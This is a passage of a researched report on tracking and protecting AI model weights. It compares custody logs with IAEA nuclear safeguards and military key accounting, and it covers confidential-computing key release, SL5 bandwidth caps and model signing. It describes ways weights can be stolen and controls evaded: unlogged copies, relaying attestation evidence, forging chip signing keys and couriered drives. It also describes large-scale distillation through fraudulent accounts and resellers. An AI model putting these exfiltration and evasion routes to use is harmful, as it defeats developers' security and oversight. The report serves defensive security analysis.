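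The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies these accounts around the world, treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity. Its safeguards glossary defines this as roughly the amount at which inspectors can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb (IAEA, 2022). Four losses the size of the missing 2 kg would reach that threshold, so inspectors also add up the differences over several periods. The threshold is partly a convention. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency accepted its first numerical goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

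Some of the 2 kg may be measurement error. For plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent when the operator closes the balance, or about 1 kg here. A 2 kg gap would therefore justify some questions but would not prove theft. At a plant handling 8 tonnes a year, the same 1 per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Critics have long pointed to this weakness, and the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that such large flows will keep tempting anyone who wants a small secret stockpile. Inspectors therefore add cameras and seals, and at some plants they check the balance more often.

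The plant operator measures the nuclear material and keeps the records, the state reports the figures to the IAEA, and the IAEA verifies them with its own measurements. The IAEA's inspectors do not work for the plant, unlike the auditors in the EU's tobacco system, whom the manufacturers choose and pay.

Anyone who takes plutonium has to explain or hide the missing material. The IAEA's list of ways to do this includes falsifying records, hiding the theft within the measurement error, borrowing material from another plant during an inspection, and replacing the real fuel with dummy fuel. Each takes extra work and gives inspectors another chance to notice something wrong.

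### The same sum for Heron

Files at first seem easier to account for than plutonium because they resemble the fuel assemblies at most reactors, which stay whole and which inspectors can count. The IAEA expects the unaccounted amount at such sites to be zero and investigates if it is not. Heron's log can be balanced in the same way. Six of its first seven entries added a file, and the evaluator's deletion removed one.

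| | Plutonium area | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 kg | 0 files |
| Increases | 20 kg | 6 files |
| Decreases | 30 kg | 1 file |
| Stock according to the books | 90 kg | 5 files |
| Stock counted | 88 kg | 5 files |
| Unaccounted for | 2 kg | 0 files |

There are six files, counting the engineer's unlogged copy of a41f on the spare server. The inspectors went to the developer's store and the cloud provider and found the five files they expected. Every hash matched, and every signature was valid.

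If the inspectors had also searched the spare server, they would have counted six files, and the unaccounted amount would have been minus one. Nuclear accountants call a negative result a gain. But the inspectors would already have found the extra copy, so they would not need the calculation to detect it.

Stolen plutonium is missing from the place that inspectors already watch, but stealing Heron by copying it changes nothing there, so the only lasting evidence may be wherever the copy went. If there is one stray copy on the developer's disks, inspectors who search a random tenth of those disks have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. They have no chance of finding a copy on a drive in somebody's flat.

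Checking a transfer at both ends is also less useful when the item can be copied. If one plant ships a drum it weighed at 100 kg of uranium oxide and the next plant weighs it at 95 kg, the plants have to account for the missing 5 kg. Matching hashes show that Heron reached the cloud provider intact, but the hashes would also match if someone had copied it on the way.

Recovery is also less conclusive for model weights. If police find the missing 2 kg of plutonium, the accounts balance again and the matter may be closed. If they find a drive containing Heron, they know only that at least one stolen copy existed. The thief may have made ten more, and the drive would look the same either way. One complete copy of Heron is also enough to run it, so losing a copy is not like losing a harmless quarter of the significant quantity of plutonium.

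A log can be good evidence that somebody made a particular copy, but it cannot by itself show that no other copy exists. Showing that also requires knowing that nobody could have made a copy without creating an entry, which depends on the computers that hold the weights.

Nuclear inspectors have faced a version of this problem. Their balances covered only the material that states declared, and inspectors later discovered undeclared material and activities in some countries. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to a new model agreement in 1997. Where a state has accepted this wider agreement, the agency can now conclude that all of that state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, after a broad evaluation finds "no indications" of diversion or of undeclared material.

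That conclusion is also a judgement that something is absent, but more evidence supports it than would support a similar statement about weights. Making plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb normally takes a reactor or an industrial plant, which inspectors' site visits and environmental samples may reveal, whereas copying Heron takes only a portable drive.

### OpenAI's "no indications"

OpenAI used the same two words in October 2026. On 30 September, its staff had found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. The charge concerns intercepting conversations, not taking weights, and no court has convicted him.

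Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, reports that OpenAI said it had "no indications" so far that the employee had improperly opened or taken model weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI does not appear to have published the records behind this statement. The evidence investigators have described is mostly about the recorder, and includes office camera footage, questions to a chatbot about building and encrypting recordings, and questions to a workplace tool about where executives met.

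A developer making such a statement about an employee could draw on several kinds of record.

| Record | What a clean result supports | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access log for the weights | The employee's account did not open the files in that store | Use of a colleague's account, or of a copy kept elsewhere |
| Network traffic | No large transfer left through the monitored connections | A slow transfer in small pieces, or a drive carried out of the building |
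| Company laptop and phone | Investigators found no weights on those devices | Personal devices, or files that the employee had thoroughly erased |
| List of known copies | Each listed copy is where it should be | Copies that nobody listed |

OpenAI says it took back the engineer's equipment and suspended his network access before the arrest, so it could at least have examined the equipment. Several clean results together are stronger evidence against theft than any one alone, because a thief would have to avoid every kind of record.

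How far a clean search lowers suspicion depends on how many thefts the records would reveal. Suppose investigators in another case start with a 5 per cent suspicion that an employee copied the weights. If the records would reveal 90 per cent of such thefts, a clean search lowers the suspicion to about 0.5 per cent. If they would reveal only 30 per cent, it falls only to about 3.6 per cent. The company could truthfully say "no indications" in both cases. Outsiders do not know what share of thefts OpenAI's records would reveal. The December report that security assessments put OpenAI at or below the third of RAND's five levels gives some reason not to assume that the share is very high.

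Nothing public contradicts OpenAI's carefully worded statement, but the company did not claim that no weights left the building.

A similar distinction has since become central to the court case. On 24 November, a judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), relaying CNBC, reports that his lawyer's motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors objected that the motion presumed their investigation was complete. They have since asked for an order returning him to custody (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

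The recorder was also easier to find than a stolen file would be. A security team found it by sweeping the room, whereas a copy of the weights could have left the building without leaving anything there to find.

### Changed files and published files

Nuclear accounts also have the advantage of a unit that still applies after processing. Operators record grams of contained plutonium, whether it is a metal, an oxide powder or dissolved in acid, so changing its chemical form does not remove it from the accounts.

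Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its hash. The log connects 7c09 to its compressed version only because the developer recorded the link, and a thief who alters a stolen copy records nothing. Even an exhaustive search for the original hash would miss the altered copy. Investigators could recognise it only by testing the model itself.

The log also needs a rule for when to stop tracking a model. The IAEA can end safeguards on nuclear material that is used up, too diluted to be of any nuclear use, or practically impossible to recover. For Heron, someone would have to decide whether to track a version that a customer has fine-tuned, a version with half its parameters removed, or a small model trained partly on Heron's answers. If the log covers too few of these derived models, a developer can escape tracking with an hour of further training, but if it covers too many, it fills up with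 models that pose little risk.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no custody left to track, because nobody controls who holds a copy or has any reason to record the next one. If Heron's developer put e2b6 on a public website, thousands of strangers could have it by the evening. The log could still show when the developer published the file, and people could check their downloads against its hash. A leak also ends custody once enough people have the file.

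The developer could still have good reason to track what it had not published. Checkpoint a41f, for example, was saved before Heron was trained to follow instructions, and may answer requests that e2b6 refuses. The value of the log would then depend on how much the private models differ from the public one, which might be a lot or almost not at all.

This limits what a custody log could do internationally. China's Ministry of Commerce says the country's open-source models are available to companies around the world, including American ones (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). An agreement to track weights could cover the unpublished models of developers in both countries, but it would come too late for models already published.

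### Taking the capability and leaving the file

The ministry was replying to an accusation about distillation, which lets a rival obtain some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. The rival sends the model many questions, stores the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include step-by-step reasoning, the new model can learn to imitate that too. Developers routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap ones. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

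The volume of data is modest. According to the national security site Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, or about 670 per account. At 4 kilobytes per exchange, a rough guess for a page of text, the total would be 64 gigabytes, about 3 per cent of the size of Heron. The data would also leave through the developer's normal service, as answers to users. A developer can restrict how much data flows out of the store where it keeps the weights, but restricting answers would limit what its customers pay for.

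In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest official accusation of distillation so far. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also say distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy and makes training a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

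The agencies say companies sent questions to the developers directly, through cloud providers, and through resellers that hide who the user is. Companies also used a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get round regional restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of programmers. When a developer blocked one route, software switched to another.

Some of the dates in the advisory conflict. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the first release of R1. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. The general charge could still be true, and it fits what Anthropic had already disclosed, but the mistake is a reason to be careful with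 claims about which model was distilled from which. The list for Moonshot also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download.

China rejected the US advisory on distillation within days. The Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American companies that have distilled Chinese models. According to Xinhua, it accused the United States of double standards and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The Foreign Ministry also dismissed the claims, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026).

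The two governments disagree less about distillation than their rhetoric implies. The American agencies also call it legitimate and useful, but they object to companies evading restrictions and breaking the terms of service. In its reply, as reported by Xinhua, China's Commerce Ministry defends distillation but does not address the disguised accounts.

A custody log for weights could not help settle this, since every file stayed where it was. The relevant evidence is in usage records, which show who opened an account, how they paid and what they asked. The agencies recommend that developers look for signs such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage. They also recommend comparing records with cloud platforms and resellers, because the Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests so that no single provider would see the full amount. Finally, they suggest subtly changing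 the answers given to suspected distillers, which could leave a wrongly suspected customer with worse answers.

Usage records also have gaps. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that developers may find it fairly simple to stop direct attacks, but that rivals can also buy other people's conversations with a model. In that case, the developer's records would show only ordinary customer use.

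Still, distillation is not as good as having the weights. The rival needs its own capable model to start from, has to pay for the training, and captures mainly the abilities its questions bring out. The White House official Michael Kratsios argued in an April 2026 memo that developers who build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). He had an interest in discouraging them, and the September advisory describes large savings in time and money. Both claims could be true if a distilled model is cheap to make and good at familiar tasks but less reliable elsewhere. Someone who stole Heron's weights would get all of its abilities at once, so the file is still worth guarding, even though that blocks only one way of copying those abilities.

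### What an incomplete log is still good for

Supporters of custody logs can accept that a log may miss some copies and still think it worth keeping. Most crimes leave incomplete records, and investigators still solve many of them. A log can discourage insiders from making unauthorized copies, help to date a breach, and make any unlogged copy evidence that somebody broke a rule.

The threat from insiders is real. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios. An employee who knows that opening a41f creates a signed entry also knows that investigators would start with a short list of names. Nobody can say how much this deters theft. The IAEA counts deterrence among its own objectives and expects it to grow with the chance of detection, but calls it essentially impossible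 to quantify.

Deterrence should work best on people with a career and a home to lose. It should work less well on someone who plans to leave the country, and hardly at all on a foreign hacker using a stolen password, whose actions would be logged under an innocent person's name. The OpenAI case suggests that even employees may not be deterred. If the allegations are true, cameras in an office did not deter the engineer from planting a recorder there and going back for it on 5 October, after the company had restricted his access. The cameras did give investigators much of their evidence.

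Investigators can date a breach well when the stolen file turns up. The developer created e2b6 at 11:17 on 2 April, so nobody could have stolen it before then. Once a company knows when a breach happened, it can also work out which passwords to change and which other files the thief could have reached. But investigators need a copy of the stolen file to date the breach. A thief who wants attention may publish the weights, while an intelligence agency would probably run them quietly on its own computers, and investigators might never learn that there was a breach.

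The argument about unlogged copies is the strongest of the three. Without a log, an engineer found with a41f on a spare server can say that copying it was normal, and the developer may be unable to show otherwise. If the rules require an entry for every copy, the missing entry is itself a violation, and nobody has to prove what the engineer meant to do with the file. Similarly, a state that hides plutonium it had to declare under a nuclear agreement has broken that agreement, whether or not inspectors can show that it was building a bomb.

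A missing log entry is useful evidence of theft only if people log nearly every copy they make. Suppose a search finds 41 unlogged copies of a model's weights, and researchers in a hurry made 40 of them. The 41st will look like carelessness too, even if a thief made it. The developer would therefore have to make logging automatic, or at least easier than skipping it. Someone also has to search for unlogged copies, and needs the right to search wherever they are kept.

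These conditions are easiest to meet when a developer is investigating a theft from its own servers and can question its own staff. A regulator looking for a copy the developer has hidden is in a much weaker position, because the developer may know which rooms the inspectors will visit. The regulator should rely on a clean log only to the extent that the developer's computers make it hard to copy the weights without leaving a record.

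## Can hardware and encryption keys make copying leave a record?

A developer that cannot record every copy of its weights could encrypt them and log each time a computer receives the decryption key. If it stores Heron only in encrypted form, anyone who copies the file gets 2 terabytes of what looks like random data and cannot run the model without the key, which is typically 32 bytes long. The number of encrypted copies would then matter much less.

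An encryption key is also a file, short enough for someone to write on one line of a notebook. Encryption can therefore make copying leave a record only if people never see the key and the machine that holds it releases it only to computers that can prove what software they are running.

Confidential computing makes that proof possible. It uses processors that close off part of their memory, even to the computer's owner and operating system. Companies have mostly sold it to protect customers' data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes one such product, from the Canadian developer Cohere, which is meant to stop both Cohere and the cloud provider from seeing what customers send to a model. The same hardware can hide a model from the company that hosts it.

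### From an encrypted file to a running model

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a reference design from the leading maker of AI chips, sets out the sequence. For Heron's deployment at the cloud provider on 6 April, it would run as follows:

1. The developer encrypts e2b6 and builds and signs the software that will run it. It gives the key to a key service, along with a policy on when to release it.
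2. The cloud provider starts that software in a protected environment. The hardware hashes the software as it loads, and engineers call the result a measurement.
3. A verifier sends a fresh random number. The main processor and the GPU, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, return signed evidence of their state that includes this number. This is attestation.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy. It rejects unexpected software, disabled security features and revoked certificates.
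5. The key service sends the key over an encrypted channel, and the software decrypts Heron inside the protected memory.

The random number stops an attacker from recording an approved machine's answer and replaying it later. But an attacker could still pass along an approved machine's evidence as it arrives and wait for the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI developer, describes a defence against this. The evidence includes a public key that the protected environment has just created. The key service uses it to encrypt the model's key, so the attacker receives a message that only the approved machine can open.

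The last step is to log the key's release. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives this job to a "key-release authority", which also keeps the list of approved measurements. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise recommend logging every use of the key service to decrypt weights, so that investigators can trace any illicit use.

### The engineer's spare server

If Heron's developer had used such a system from the start, part of its key log might look like this:

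| Time | Requesting machine | File | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March, 10:31 | Evaluator's server | a41f | 3be7, approved | Key released |
| 12 March, 23:40 | Spare research server | a41f | 90c2, not on the list | Refused |
| 6 April, 08:02 | Cloud server 14 | e2b6 | 5d90, approved | Key released |

The engineer can still copy the encrypted a41f to the spare server without making a log entry. But the copy will not run without the key, and the server's request for the key is recorded even if it is refused.

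This works only if no unencrypted copy exists. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to running a finished model, and note that an insecure backup could defeat it. Training normally leaves the weights unencrypted in the developer's own storage. An engineer who copied a41f after training finished at 09:12 on 3 March, but before the weights were encrypted, would never need the key service. The developer can harden those machines and destroy the unencrypted files as soon as it encrypts them, or it can train inside a protected environment from the start.

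A stolen encrypted copy also keeps some value, because a thief can store it for years in the hope of obtaining the key or breaking the encryption with better computers. Changing the key later does not help, because the stolen copy still opens with the old one. The developer can limit the damage by encrypting each custodian's copy with a different key, which would also allow the log to record whose copy a machine had opened.

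### What each party still has to trust

Confidential computing lets companies work together with less need to trust each other, but each party still depends on hardware and software that others made.

| Party | What the hardware protects it from | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The host's staff reading the weights from disk or memory | The chips, the key service, and the program that decrypts the weights |
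| Cloud provider | Suspicion that its own staff read the weights or customers' data | That the program does not leak its customers' data |
| Customer | The host's staff reading its questions and the answers | That the program does not store or forward them |

Everyone has to trust the program in the protected environment, because it handles the decrypted weights and the customers' questions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to audit its source code. The parties also need to know that the running program came from that code. One way to check this is for each party to compile the code separately and compare the results, which works only if the same code always compiles to an identical file. According to Kerner, Cohere plans to publish the full software behind its product so that independent auditors can check it.

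The developer also has to decide where to run the key service. The cloud provider's service is the most convenient, but an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could edit the policy and decrypt the weights. A service on the developer's own machines avoids that risk, but the developer has to build it securely and connect it to the cloud over an outside network. The third option is to run the key service inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this, though it is hard to do on some current systems because their protected environments have no permanent storage.

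Whoever can change the release policy can in practice read the weights, so the custody log should also list who has that power. Old approvals are another risk. If the developer finds a security flaw in an approved program but forgets to remove the program from the policy, an attacker can start the flawed version, receive the key as the policy allows, and use the flaw to break in.

A record of key releases is also only as reliable as the service that writes it. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design does not cover. Such an administrator could release the key without logging it.

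Splitting the key would make that harder. Suppose the key is 1011. The developer picks a random half, 0110, and calculates the other half by writing 1 where the key and the first half differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. Combining the halves by the same rule gives back 1011. Somebody with only 0110 learns nothing about the key, because all sixteen keys remain equally likely. If separate organisations held the halves, and each released its half only after seeing a witnessed log entry, one corrupt holder could not release the key in secret. But losing either half would make the encrypted file useless, so each holder would need a backup.

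### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released a standard for this kind of key release called the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) that it is for developers whose customers want to run valuable models on their own machines. A contract can forbid those customers to copy the weights, but it gives the developer no technical way to stop them.

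OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The model's builder and its custodian both sign the manifest, a file that identifies the weights and lists the software and hardware evidence the parties will accept. The custodian runs the key service, which follows much the same steps as NVIDIA's.

The design also makes permission temporary. The protected software must renew its authorisation at set intervals, and if it fails to, it must stop running the model and wipe the key. If a custody log recorded each renewal, its keeper could count the machines currently allowed to run Heron, which a list of past releases cannot show. With 500 servers renewing every hour, the log would grow by 12,000 entries a day, but software could check each one against the approved list.

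OPAQUE says it has run the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. Outsiders can reproduce only weaker evidence. The public demonstration runs as an ordinary program with invented hardware evidence and a placeholder key. In Siddique's own run, it correctly released the key to approved software and refused it to a modified version. The reference software passes all 91 public tests, but according to Pogorelec, these check the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU.

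Siddique acknowledges most of this. He calls the tests a self-test, not independent certification, and says the demonstration cannot show that a real server would erase the key from its memory when permission lapsed. The specification has not reached version 1.0. The design is a plausible way to control access to weights on someone else's computers, but OPAQUE has not yet shown that it would stop a customer determined to extract them.

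### How governments account for secret keys

Armed forces have long relied on keys in this way. They send encrypted messages by radio, where anybody can record them, and concentrate on guarding the keys. The United States calls this field communications security, or COMSEC, and has a separate accounting system for it.

Each item has a short title, an edition and usually a serial number. An Army guide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes how custodians enter these details into software from a standard transfer form, along with a code that determines how they must account for the item. The software has a separate entry screen for Top Secret material that requires two-person handling, meaning nobody may be alone with it. At each shift change at a staffed communications post, the incoming supervisor and a witness count everything, check open packages page by page, and sign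 the inventory.

A central office of record tracks the most sensitive items itself and compares its records with what each local custodian reports. The U.S. Marine Corps' *EKMS-3E* (2017) is a manual for the office's audits of the custodians' accounts. Private companies are also covered, since the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.21 COMSEC* (2022) requires contractors to follow the procedures of the central office that set up their account. There is therefore precedent for an AI developer reporting its key releases to an outside office.

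Electronic keys go through the same kind of accounting. The U.S. Marine Corps' *EKMS-1E* (2017) describes a four-tier system that runs from a central facility through the services and local accounts to the people who load keys into radios. Electronic keys have their own accounting codes. Some keys stay on the central office's books until a custodian reports their destruction, while local staff account for others. Custodians can also keep a key encrypted under a second key while moving it, so that a copy made on the way is useless without the second key.

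Inspectors still find problems with these accounts. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), a security checklist, warns that uncorrected problems may lead to the loss or compromise of keys. But better bookkeeping would not have caught the worst known failure. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold key lists to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s and later recruited a fellow sailor, Jerry Whitworth, to supply more. They photographed the lists and left the originals in place, so inventories, which count originals, could not reveal the copying. The FBI arrested Walker in 1985 after a tip from his former wife.

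Walker could photograph the keys because people had to handle them. Two-person rules reduce that risk, but if the hardware is secure, never letting readable keys leave it removes the opportunity. Military users replace many keys daily, so one stolen key exposes only one day's messages. But a thief with Heron's key and a copy of the file it encrypts could open that copy for as long as they kept both.

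### Where the protection ends

A model has to be unencrypted while it runs. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for models of this size. The full weights are therefore readable inside the protected memory, and the approved program can do whatever its code allows. Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is safe. Siddique points out that an attested application still has any export function it was approved with.

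Even a program without such a function might leak data. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) that attackers could combine individually permitted operations to get data out, and say that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

Physical access is a more basic problem. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models, the lists of attacks a product is meant to resist, exclude physical attacks, and NVIDIA excludes them in its design. Pogorelec notes that researchers have published physical attacks on confidential-computing chips.

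This matters most if the developer is worried about people with physical access to the server. A remote hacker can't touch it, but a customer who runs Heron on its own premises can open the cabinet at any time, and so can a cloud provider's technician. If one of them extracted a chip's signing key, they could forge evidence that appears to come from an approved machine. The key service would then release Heron's key to the forger and log a normal release, because the forged evidence would carry a valid signature. The hardware therefore protects least against dishonest custodians, who are among the people a custody log is meant to cover.

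The chip makers also become trusted parties. They put the identity keys into the processors, write the low-level software that takes the measurements, and issue the certificates that let a verifier recognise a genuine chip. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker who can alter a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection. Chip makers also help write the rules for the evidence. Kovacs (2026), in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*, lists AMD and Intel among the five organisations that developed TRACE. Their involvement makes sense because they know the hardware best, but it means a developer in one country may have to trust a company in another.

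*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes dedicated hardware for storing and running weights in places where today's protected environments are not secure enough, such as sensitive national security sites. Until such hardware exists, a developer that fears an attack by a leading state also has to protect the building.

### A limit on what can leave the building

The SL5 standard attempts to specify that protection for the highest of RAND's five security levels. A non-profit task force published a preliminary draft in March 2026. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, and up to $1 billion. The acknowledgements name security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI, though the draft says this does not imply that they endorse all of it.

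Under the draft, the developer keeps its most capable models on a network with no outside connections. Any system on that network that works directly on the weights sits in a "weight enclave", an isolated group of machines in a single building. Only tested and signed software may run there, and researchers may not write and run code interactively. Operations on the weights require two authorised people.

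The most useful rule for custody is a physical cap on the rate at which data can leave each enclave. Hardware enforces the cap, so it still works if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices. The time needed to get a file out is

time = size ÷ rate

Transferring Heron's 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data-centre link, and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

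| Outbound rate | Heron, 2 terabytes | Compressed to four bits per parameter, 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 93 days |

These rates are examples. The draft leaves developers to choose a limit based on the size of the model and the attackers they expect. Because a thief can compress the weights before sending them, the developer should calculate the limit for the smallest version worth stealing.

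Having several enclaves also weakens the cap. If ten buildings each hold a copy of Heron and each may send out 1 megabit per second, a thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth of the model from each and finish in under 19 days. Legitimate traffic slows a thief down, because it uses part of the same allowance. If it takes up nine-tenths of one enclave's allowance, a thief using only the remainder would need about five years. A thief who could hide data inside the legitimate traffic would be faster, so the draft also calls for monitoring.

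The cap suits a developer that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which is the draft's main use case. At 1 megabit per second, with roughly four bytes per token, an enclave could send out about 31,000 tokens each second. A public service that streamed 50 tokens a second to each of a million users would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and someone could copy Heron out at that rate in less than three hours. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the method works only when the model is much larger than the outputs it has to send out, and that other models need different controls. They suggest saving capacity by, for example, removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

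A bandwidth cap sized to protect weights does little against distillation. The disputed exchanges with Claude, at roughly 64 gigabytes, would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second link in six days. This is part of the reason the draft treats a model's outputs as assets that also need protection.

### The cost to training across several sites

Developers increasingly want to train one model across several sites, because a single site may not have enough electricity. The cap makes this very difficult. Machines ordinarily combine their gradients after every training step. If Heron's developer used two sites and one byte per parameter, each site would have to send the other 2 terabytes per step. At 1 megabit per second, the transfers for a run of 100,000 steps would take about 50,000 years. Even at 10 gigabits per second they would take five years, so training across sites already depends on much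 faster links or less frequent exchanges.

The draft requires transfers above the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. It offers one speculative way to do reinforcement learning (training a model on scores for its own attempts) under this rule. Each site would train separately, and couriers would carry gradients between the sites once a day. In a 100-day run, Heron would take 1,000 steps between exchanges. Researchers have trained small models with hundreds of steps between exchanges, which gives the idea some support. But the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and combining them may lose some of the progress.

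Thiergart and colleagues say that training across sites may prove infeasible under the rule, and they list it as an open question. They would consider changing the requirement if someone showed that encrypted long-distance links could withstand attacks by a leading state. For now, a developer would have to choose between this level of security and spreading one training run over several sites. Few companies are likely to give up multi-site training unless a government requires it or their competitors do the same.

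### Custody of a drive

The rule on physical media restores much of what custody records lose when the item is a file. Two people can sign for a numbered drive when it leaves and two more when it arrives. A material balance also works for the drives, though it fails for the Heron files they carry.

Drives need strict control because carrying one out is by far the fastest way to remove data. A van that takes three hours to deliver a 2-terabyte drive moves data at about 1.5 gigabits per second, roughly 1,500 times the example cap. The developer would have to limit the number of drives inside, count them often, and search people at the door for other drives, because otherwise an engineer could avoid the cap by walking out with a copy of Heron.

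A courier could still copy the encrypted contents in transit without leaving a trace, as Walker did with his key lists. The copy would be useless without the key, which the key service should release only to the receiving enclave. A thief would have to defeat the controls on both drives and keys, and requesting the key would create a log entry.

Physical media also make deletion easier to check. If the evaluator had received Heron on a numbered drive and used it only in a sealed room, both parties could have watched a machine shred the drive. The evaluator's computers could still hold copies of the weights they read during testing, so the developer would want to inspect or destroy their storage too.

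## How can changes to a model be recorded, and an unrecorded copy recognised?

A model gets a new hash every time someone changes it, whereas a numbered drive keeps its number whatever is on it. Developers change their models often, so a custody log has to link each new file to the files it came from. If someone leaves out a link, or makes a copy that the log does not list, investigators have to recognise the model by other means.

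### Signing a model

Publishers of open models already sign them so that users can check what they have downloaded. A model usually consists of several files. Heron might have 400 weight files of 5 gigabytes each, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, a software-security group, released a format that covers all of a model's files with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the signing software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature is a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. The recipient hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

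CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends splitting the largest files so that many processors can hash them at once. With 100 processors, hashing Heron could take 10 seconds instead of 17 minutes, if the storage could supply the data fast enough. The cloud provider could then check e2b6 every time a server loaded it.

The signer can use a long-lived key, but somebody might steal it. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by tying each signature to a login. An employee or training system at the developer logs in, Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate, and a public log records the signature, the certificate and the hash of the signed manifest. The weights stay private, but a rival could count the signatures and see when the developer made them. The format also works with a private Sigstore installation, which a frontier developer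 would probably prefer.

Google, which helped to develop the signing software, overstates the public log's protection when it says that the log makes split views impossible, so every user gets exactly the same model. Readers still have to compare the log's top values to rule out split views. A developer could also openly sign two versions of a model and send them to different customers. The log would list both versions, but someone would have to check it to notice.

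According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The signature protects users from a tampered download but does not prevent copying. CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it after training but before publication.

### Connecting each file to its parents

Heron's log entries for fine-tuning and compression each list an old hash and a new one. Merging is more complicated because a merged model has at least two parents. Suppose the developer also fine-tunes a41f on medical texts, which produces c4d8, and then averages the parameters of c4d8 and 7c09. A parameter that is 0.30 in one model and 0.34 in the other becomes 0.32, and the merged file has the hash 51ba.

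| New file | Step | Parent models | Other inputs to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7c09 | Fine-tuning to follow instructions | a41f | Example conversations, training code, settings |
| e2b6 | Compression | 7c09 | Compression software, settings |
| c4d8 | Fine-tuning on medicine | a41f | Medical texts, training code, settings |
| 51ba | Merging | 7c09 and c4d8 | Merging software, weight given to each parent |

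*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed records of this kind that link a model's weights to its data, code and configuration. If someone finds a security flaw in a training program, the developer can use the links to list every model the program produced.

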